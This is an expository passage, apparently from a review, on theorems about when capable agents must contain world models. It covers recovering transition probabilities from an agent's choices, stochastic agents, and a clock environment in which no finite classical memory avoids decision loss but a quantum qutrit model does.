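In the proof, the limit on failures keeps the switch out of the far tails of the outcome distribution, and Chebyshev's inequality then limits its distance from the average. A bet on 100 runs has depth 201, so for the machine with $\delta=0.5$ the bound is 0.071, almost three times the largest error that can occur. When the failure rate $\delta$ is small and the depth $n$ is large, the error is of order $\delta/\sqrt n$ plus a term of order $1/n$.

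Rare transitions are much harder to recover accurately. For a transition with probability one in a million, the error bound at depth 201 with $\delta=0.1$ is about 105 times that probability. An agent can therefore ignore such a transition and still satisfy the limit on failures. So competence at ordinary goals is weak evidence that an agent's model covers a rare event, such as a pedestrian in a car's path.

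### Recovering a model from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm that compares streaks of successes with streaks of failures. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8. The chance of ten successes in a row is 10.7%, while the chance of one failure is 20% and the chance of two failures in a row is 4%. An exact planner therefore bets on the ten successes only when the alternative requires at least two failures. The algorithm uses the point where the planner switches bets to estimate the probability at about 0.79.

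The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent learned a model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and used it to plan. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered transition probabilities across ten agents for each amount of training.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
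|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error at every goal depth, but goals deeper than about 100 hardly reduced it further. The remaining error is presumably in the agents' models, so more questioning cannot correct it.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any agent. The algorithm still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low. Its average error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the depth at which agents could keep their average failure rate to 0.04.

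Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. The experiment does not test that conclusion, because all the agents had explicit models from the start. It shows that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone, but not that training without a model would produce one.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The result fails for goals that an agent must achieve at the next step. Suppose the machine is Good. If the goal is for it to be Good at the next step, the best action is Repair, which is certain to succeed. If the goal is for it to be Worn, the best action is Run, the only one that can succeed. These choices are the same for every wear probability above zero, so we can't infer anything more about its size from them.

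Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general. An agent's best choices for one-step goals may show that one action is at least as likely as another to produce some outcome. But the same choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and there the probability of any one outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. Deeper goals avoid this problem because the agent can commit to a bet with its first action and then face the same random process whichever bet it chose.

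Single decisions were still enough in Richens and Everitt's theorem because the observer mixed two environments in known proportions. The observer could then estimate an unknown probability from the proportion at which the agent's choice switched. The known payment served the same purpose in the machine with varied pay, although there the agent also had to value the future correctly.

### What a low average regret leaves open

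Both theorems limit the regret on every task, but tests usually measure the average. An average can hide complete failure on a few tasks, such as all the goals that depend on one particular transition. The average is also less sensitive to small errors in the model. Suppose the pay for running a Worn machine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Assumed wear | Pay at which the choice switches | Largest regret at any pay | Average regret over all pays |
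|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.431 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.403 | 0.028 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0.377 | 0.054 | 0.0015 |
| 0.7 | 0.328 | 0.103 | 0.0053 |
| 0.9 | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.0171 |

Doubling the error in the wear probability from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the largest regret but multiplies the average by about 3.6. This is because a larger error produces wrong choices at more levels of pay, and those choices also have more regret. The average therefore falls quickly as the model improves, and it can be very small even when the error is noticeable. For example, an average regret of 0.0015 corresponds to a wear probability that is off by a fifth of its true value.

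Averaging decision loss over time on a single task gives even less information about the model's accuracy. If the pay stays at 0.25, every model that leads the agent to repair a Worn machine has a mean decision loss of zero on the agent's own run. A low mean decision loss is therefore little evidence of an accurate model unless the agent has faced many situations in which different models would lead to different choices.

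*What Capable Agents Must Know* derives a result from average regret, using tasks in which the agent bets on what will follow its actions. The regret of a wrong choice is at least the task's margin, so if the average regret over all tasks is 0.01, wrong choices in tasks with margins of 0.2 or more make up at most 5% of all choices. When enough tasks have large margins, the agent's memory must therefore distinguish between histories that call for different bets. Tasks with tiny margins provide no such evidence, because a wrong choice in them hardly raises the average.

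### Agents that choose at random

Richens and colleagues assume in their theorem that the agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal, and that it sees the whole state. They were unsure what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

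An agent that chooses between the two bets on the machine by tossing a fair coin wins half the time, whatever the wear probability. Even the best policy wins at most every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most 0.5, although its choices contain no information about wear. An agent with a failure rate below 0.5 has to favour the better bet whenever the two differ enough, and the observer looks for the point at which its preference changes.

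After $N$ runs, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the machine with 100 runs and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 0.079, compared with 0.053 under the original theorem. As $\delta$ approaches one half, $L$ grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent must handle. In the original proof, "at most four wears in ten runs" is a list of every order in which those wears could occur. The two bets together list 1,024 orders for ten runs and about $10^{30}$ for 100 runs. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$ for goals of depth $n$. This makes the theorem's assumption that the agent is general easier to accept, since a bet on one streak against another is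 a far simpler instruction.

### What it means to contain a model

An agent contains a model, in this sense, if an observer can calculate the transition probabilities from its policy. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with these probabilities or knows them in any deeper sense. Suppose an operator follows a printed rule to repair a Worn machine whenever running it pays less than 0.431. The rule does not state the probability of wear, and the operator may never have thought about it. But anyone who knows the machine's other parameters can calculate from the rule that this probability is 0.5.

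Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that always takes the same action. Their own theorem shows that an agent's policy must contain enough information to simulate the environment.

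The theorem is also relevant to Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by sensing and reacting. Reacting does not help with the bets on the machine, because the agent must choose one before it sees any of the runs. The information must already be in its policy. An agent that learns quickly after deployment might barely need this information beforehand, but it would not have low regret from the first decision.

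A recovered model may differ from what the agent has learned. For example, if an agent has a perfect model but its planner never considers a repair, an observer who assumed exact planning would infer a wear probability above 8/9. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can underestimate an agent's knowledge in this way, and that examining the agent's internal activity may sometimes reveal more. If the agent chooses nearly optimally by its own model, the algorithm recovers that model, even if it is wrong. Only low regret in the true environment makes the recovered probabilities accurate.

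A model accurate enough for every goal can lack causal knowledge. Suppose a machine's temperature and vibration always rise together. An agent can plan perfectly if it predicts both, without knowing whether one causes the other. But if an engineer fits a damper that stops the vibration, the agent needs that causal knowledge to predict whether the machine will still overheat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

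Some researchers hope to extract models from capable agents and use them to check plans in domains that nobody has modelled. This would be most valuable where an evaluator has no other way to learn the transition probabilities, but in those domains it is also hard to establish that the agent's regret is low. To test the agent's bets on the machine, for example, an evaluator has to let the agent carry them out, and can then count directly how often the machine wears out in each test of 100 runs. Extraction saves trials only if the agent's competence on tested goals carries over to untested ones.

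## A world in which more memory does not remove the loss

Lumbreras and colleagues constructed an environment in which giving a world model more memory never fully prevents it from losing information that matters to a decision. Along one possible trajectory, every classical model with a finite memory fails in one of two ways, and a larger memory only delays the failure.

### The clock

The environment is a clock that ticks until it breaks. At each reset it draws a hidden lifetime $L$, a whole number that may be zero. If the agent keeps choosing the action Wait, the clock gives $L$ Ticks and then a Break, which resets it. The clock's age is the number of Ticks since the last reset. The agent's two other actions, Maintain and Probe, always reset the clock, so only Wait can make it older. Maintain resets the clock without testing it, while Probe first shows whether it would have ticked once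 more.

The lifetimes follow the law

$$\Pr(L=\ell)=\lambda^{\ell}\,\sin^2\!\Big(\frac{\ell\alpha}{2}\Big)\quad\text{for }\ell\ge 1,$$

and $L=0$ has the remaining probability. The constant $\lambda$ is above 0 and at most 1/2, so long lifetimes are exponentially rare. The squared sine makes some lengths much rarer than their neighbours, and because $\alpha$ is not a rational multiple of $\pi$, the pattern of likely and unlikely lengths never repeats. Statisticians studied processes of this kind in the 1960s. Simple matrix formulas give their probabilities, yet no random process with finitely many hidden states can generate them.

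The agent's decision depends on $S(t)$, the chance that a clock of age $t$ will tick again. In Lumbreras and colleagues' numerical example, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is $\pi/\sqrt2$, about 127 degrees. A lifetime of exactly 3 then has a probability of only 0.002, so a clock that has reached age 3 nearly always ticks again.

The rewards contain a constant $\eta$ between 0 and $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.4$ and $\eta=0.1$, the reward for Wait is $-1.1$ whether the clock ticks or breaks, and the reward for Maintain is $-0.1$. Probe earns 0.5 after a Tick and loses 0.5 after a Break, so its average reward is $S(t)-0.5$. Subtracting Maintain's reward leaves a difference of $S(t)-0.4$. Probe and Maintain both reset the clock, so they differ only in their immediate rewards. In general, the best action is Probe when $S(t)$ is above $\lambda$ and Maintain when it is below, whatever the discount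 factor. The decision margin is the distance between $S(t)$ and $\lambda$.

Wait is never the best action. It yields 1 less than Maintain, and its only possible benefit is an older clock, on which Probe beats Maintain by at most 0.6.

The table lists a clock's first ages. The second column gives the chance of reaching each age before a Break when an operator starts from a reset and keeps waiting.

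| Age | Chance of reaching it | Chance of another Tick | Best action | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.456 | Probe | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.295 | Maintain | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.247 | Maintain | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.0332 | 0.931 | Probe | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.0309 | 0.230 | Maintain | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0.0071 | 0.361 | Maintain | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.0026 | 0.779 | Probe | 0.379 |
| 7 | 0.0020 | 0.186 | Maintain | 0.214 |
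| 8 | 0.0004 | 0.537 | Probe | 0.137 |
| 9 | 0.0002 | 0.617 | Probe | 0.217 |

All of Lumbreras and colleagues' results concern a single trajectory, in which every action is Wait and every outcome is a Tick. After each Tick, they compare the action the model would recommend with the best action.

### Indecisive, or wrong half the time

One of the two failures is loss of decision resolution, in which the model's margin shrinks towards zero at histories where the true margin stays large. Precisely, there is a fixed amount $\Delta$ such that, for any positive threshold and any point in the run, some later history has a true margin of at least $\Delta$ and a model margin below the threshold. A model margin that is small but stays above some positive level does not count.

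By the theorem, every finite classical model either loses decision resolution along the trajectory or recommends a wrong action at least half the time in the long run. In the second case, its mean decision loss is at least a positive constant that does not depend on memory size or the discount factor. A classical model's memory has $N$ distinct states, like a register in an ordinary computer, and the model may move between them at random.

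**The memory approaches a repeating pattern.** After each Wait and Tick, the model updates the probabilities of its $N$ states by multiplying them by a fixed matrix with no negative entries and rescaling the result. Perron–Frobenius theory, which describes repeated multiplication by such a matrix, implies that for some period $p$, the probabilities converge when sampled every $p$ steps. With three states, a period of 6 always works.

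**The clock does not.** The chance that a run of waiting lasts at least $t$ Ticks has an exact formula. For the numerical example and $t\ge1$, it is

$$\Pr(L\ge t)=0.4^{\,t}\,\big[0.833-0.390\cos(t\alpha+0.251)\big],$$

and $S(t)$ is this quantity at $t+1$ divided by the same quantity at $t$. It depends only on the angle $t\alpha$, which advances by 127 degrees with each Tick and never returns exactly to an earlier position. By a theorem of Hermann Weyl, the angles spread evenly round the circle, even along every $p$-th step. $S(t)$ is above $\lambda$ on exactly half of the circle. So along each of the $p$ interlaced sequences of ages, Probe is best half the time and Maintain is best the other half.

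**The model's choice cannot keep following the best action.** The model's action values depend continuously on its memory, so they also converge along every $p$-th step. If the limits for the two highest-valued actions are equal in one of the interlaced sequences, the model's margin vanishes along that sequence while the true margin keeps returning to 0.3 or more, so the model loses decision resolution. If the limits differ in every sequence, the model eventually recommends one fixed action in each. A fixed action is wrong at half of the ages if it is Probe or Maintain, and at all of them if it is Wait.

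The size of the loss follows from averaging over the circle. Write $f(x)$ for the chance of another Tick when the clock's angle is $x$. A model that always recommends Probe or always recommends Maintain has a mean decision loss of

$$L_P=\frac1{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\max\big(\lambda-f(x),0\big)\,dx \quad\text{or}\quad L_M=\frac1{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\max\big(f(x)-\lambda,0\big)\,dx.$$

For their example, Lumbreras and colleagues give these losses as 0.0816 for always probing and 0.1660 for always maintaining. The smaller value is the lower bound in the theorem. Always maintaining loses more because the chance of a Tick ranges from 0.16 to 1, which means Maintain can be worse than Probe by up to 0.6, but Probe can be worse than Maintain by at most 0.24.

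### Three states that always choose correctly

The theorem does not say that every finite model has a mean decision loss, and some have none. A classical model with three memory states can recommend the best action at every age of this clock. Its memory moves round a ring, usually by one place after a Tick and sometimes by two, and some of its states tick more readily than others. In this model, the chance that a run of waiting lasts at least $t$ Ticks is

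$$0.4^{\,t}\,\big[1.294-0.3\times0.8^{\,t}\cos(t\alpha+0.196)\big].$$

This is the true formula with different constants and a wave that fades by a fifth with every Tick. The wave fades because the random moves gradually blur the model's position on the ring.

In both formulas, the chance of another Tick exceeds 0.4 exactly when the bracket is larger at $t+1$ than at $t$. If the phase is set to an exact value near 0.196, the two brackets rise and fall together, so the model's prediction is always on the correct side of 0.4. For ages 0 to 6 it predicts 0.590, 0.355, 0.356, 0.484, 0.359, 0.395 and 0.435. These predictions are poor, but each leads to the best action in the table above. With the right rewards and resets, this model has a mean decision loss of zero on the trajectory that the theorem is about.

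The model fails by losing resolution. Its margin between the two values is never more than about $0.2\times0.8^t$, and at age 50 it is little more than one millionth. An agent that solves the model exactly still chooses correctly, but one that estimates the two values from simulated probes would need about 140 billion probes at that age to reduce the standard error to the size of the margin, even if it compared only the immediate rewards. Rounding errors could also reverse a choice with so small a margin. In this world, an agent with finite memory must therefore either lose reward or compute with ever-increasing precision.

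The theorem about values has no such exception. Lumbreras and colleagues prove that along the same trajectory, every finite classical model has an average error above a fixed level in both the action values and the optimal value. For this example, their formulas give lower bounds of 0.248 for the action values and 0.166 for the optimal value. The three-state model has errors at least that large, yet an agent that follows it never takes a wrong action.

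### What larger memories achieved

Lumbreras and colleagues also fitted classical models with 5, 50 and 500 memory states to the clock. Each model had to predict the chance of another Tick at every age from 0 to 1,000. They ran the optimisation ten times for each size, from different random starts, and kept the best result, so better models of each size may exist.

Models with more memory tracked the true chance to later ages. But eventually each model's predictions approached a single number while the true chance kept oscillating, and the share of wrong recommendations approached one half at every memory size.

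A further set of fits shows that a larger memory can lead to a larger loss. Models with 18, 100 and 479 states settled at predictions of 0.4076, 0.3828 and 0.4072. The first and third predictions are above the threshold of 0.4, so an agent using either model probes at all late ages and has a mean decision loss of 0.0816. The 100-state model's prediction is just below the threshold, so an agent using it maintains at all late ages and has a mean decision loss of 0.1660, about twice as high.

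All three predictions lie close to 0.4 because the chance of surviving to age $t$ shrinks by a factor of 0.4 per Tick on average, which makes 0.4 a natural prediction for a model that no longer tracks the phase. The threshold between the two actions is also 0.4, so a slight difference in the fit decides which action the model recommends.

The fitting procedure weighted each age by how often it occurs when the clock runs undisturbed. Age 0 alone got 60% of the weight, and all ages from 10 onward together got about 0.01%. Errors at late ages therefore had little effect on the fit, so the curves there give little evidence of how well a classical memory designed for those ages could do.

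Two models that Lumbreras and colleagues built by hand do much better for a time. One is an age counter, which stores the ages from 0 to $N-1$ in its $N$ states. Its predictions are exact until the counter is full, and from then on it repeats the last one. With 32 states, it is exact up to age 31, where the chance of a Tick is 0.965. At age 32 the true chance drops to 0.350, but the counter still predicts 0.965 and recommends Probe. This first mistake has a regret of 0.050. The counter also recommends Probe at every later age, so its mean decision loss on the trajectory of endless Ticks is 0.0816.

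The other model replaces the clock's irrational rotation with a rational one. It uses one of its 100 states for the reset and the other 99 as a cycle, advancing 35/99 of a turn per Tick. The true advance is 0.000018 of a turn larger, so the model and the clock drift a quarter of a turn apart after about 14,000 Ticks, at which point half of the model's choices are wrong. As the drift continues, nearly all of its choices become wrong and later nearly all become right again, so half are wrong in the long run. The model recommends Probe at about half of its 99 positions and Maintain at the rest, so its mean decision loss is about midway between the two figures above, near 0.12. For the first few thousand Ticks it does far better than a model that always probes, but in the long run it does worse.

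A quantum memory can avoid all these errors. Lumbreras and colleagues describe a model whose memory is a qutrit, a quantum system that can be in a combination, or superposition, of three perfectly distinguishable states. After the first Tick, the memory uses only two of these states, and the angle of their superposition records the clock's phase. Each further Tick turns this angle by $\alpha$, so the angle never repeats. The operation also adjusts the weights of the two states so that the chance of the next Tick depends on the angle. The model's predictions are exact after every history, and its mean decision loss is zero on every trajectory. The quantum states for different ages overlap, so no measurement could tell them apart with certainty, but the model only has to produce the next Tick with the right probability.

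### The histories a deployed agent reaches

None of these late errors affects an agent that starts from a reset and acts optimally. At a reset, the chance of a Tick is 0.456, which is above 0.4, so the best action is Probe. Probe resets the clock and returns the agent to the same decision, so the agent probes forever and its clock never reaches age 1.

A model with a single memory state is enough to train that agent. It predicts a Tick with probability 0.456 whatever has happened before, and it ranks Probe first. That ranking is wrong at age 1 and at many later ages, but the agent never reaches those ages, so it has zero regret at every decision and loses no value.

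An error at age 0 would do more harm. If the model put the chance of a Tick there at 0.39, the agent would maintain forever, with a regret of 0.056 at each step. A developer with limited data should use it to estimate this one probability.

Lumbreras and colleagues note that Wait can be the best action under a different set of rewards. In this version of the clock, Wait earns a little after a Tick and loses almost 1 after a Break, Maintain loses a little, and Probe always loses more than Maintain. The best action then switches between Wait and Maintain as the clock ages. With $\eta=0.1$, for example, Wait is best at age 3, where the chance of a Tick is 0.931. The same kind of theorem holds, although the guaranteed share of wrong recommendations falls below one half.

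But under the alternative rewards, an optimal agent never brings the clock to age 3, though it would wait if it started there. Lumbreras and colleagues prove, as a step in their argument, that Maintain is the only best action at a reset, so the agent maintains, the clock resets, and the agent maintains again.

Other rewards could not make the late ages common either, because rewards do not affect how often the clock ticks. Even an operator who always waits has only a $2.0\times10^{-13}$ chance of getting from a reset to age 32, where the 32-state counter first makes a mistake. At one step per second, the operator would reach that age about once in 270,000 years. Each state added to the counter makes the first mistake about 2.5 times rarer on average.

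The next table gives the mean decision loss along three trajectories. The first is the agent's own run from a reset. In the second, an operator always waits, the clock ticks and breaks at its usual rates, and an evaluator records the regret of the model's recommendation at each step. The third is the theorem's run of endless Ticks.

| Model | Agent's own run | Typical run of waiting | Endless Ticks |
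|---|---|---|---|
| One memory state | 0 | 0.045 | 0.082 |
| Counter with 32 states | 0 | below $10^{-13}$ | 0.082 |
| Exact quantum model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 31 extra memory states remove practically all of the loss in the middle column but none of it in the last. Both columns are correct, because the endless run of Ticks counts as reachable but has probability zero. The theorem concerns only the last column, so it does not rule out a classical model with negligible loss on every trajectory that anyone is likely to see.

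The memories in the experiments are also tiny by ordinary computing standards. Storing one of 500 states takes nine bits. A 64-bit counter has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ states, and if the clock ticked once every nanosecond without breaking, the counter would take almost 600 years to fill. The theorem still applies to such a counter, and to any neural network with a fixed number of digits in its memory, but the failures it predicts would come too late to appear in any test or deployment.

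### The case for counting rare histories

Lumbreras and colleagues give improbable histories full weight because some of them are critical for safety, as when a pedestrian steps into an autonomous car's path. They add that adversaries could exploit a model that ranks actions wrongly in such a situation.

The argument is sound for the car but weaker for the clock. Rare histories matter when the possible loss is large enough to make up for their rarity. A large fleet of cars meets pedestrians every day, and a wrong choice may kill someone. In the clock world, rewards stay within fixed limits at every age, and a wrong choice between Probe and Maintain loses at most 0.6. On a typical run of waiting, each of the counter's mistakes from age 32 onward would have to lose more than five billion for those mistakes to add even 0.001 to the average.

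An adversary can make rare histories more frequent only to the extent that they control what happens. Someone who operates the clock before handing it to the agent can discard every run that ends too soon. This is easy against the one-state model, because the clock reaches age 1, where the model's recommendation is wrong, in almost half of all attempts. Against the 32-state counter, the adversary would need about five trillion attempts on average, because they cannot make the clock tick. Forging a record of 32 Ticks would avoid the wait, but a forged record would also mislead an agent with an exact model.

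There would be more reason for concern in a world where every agent with a finite classical model kept losing reward on histories it often reaches. The clock is not such a world, and the theorems about it do not establish whether one exists.

Lumbreras and colleagues name other open questions about the quantum model. Their qutrit is free of noise, and they have not worked out what their results imply for a real device, where small phase errors would presumably build up over a long wait. They also ask what happens when the agent has to estimate values from a limited number of measurements, and whether a model could learn the right quantum operations, which they derive in the paper from the known lifetime law. The paper appears to have drawn no published response by early October 2026, two months after its release.
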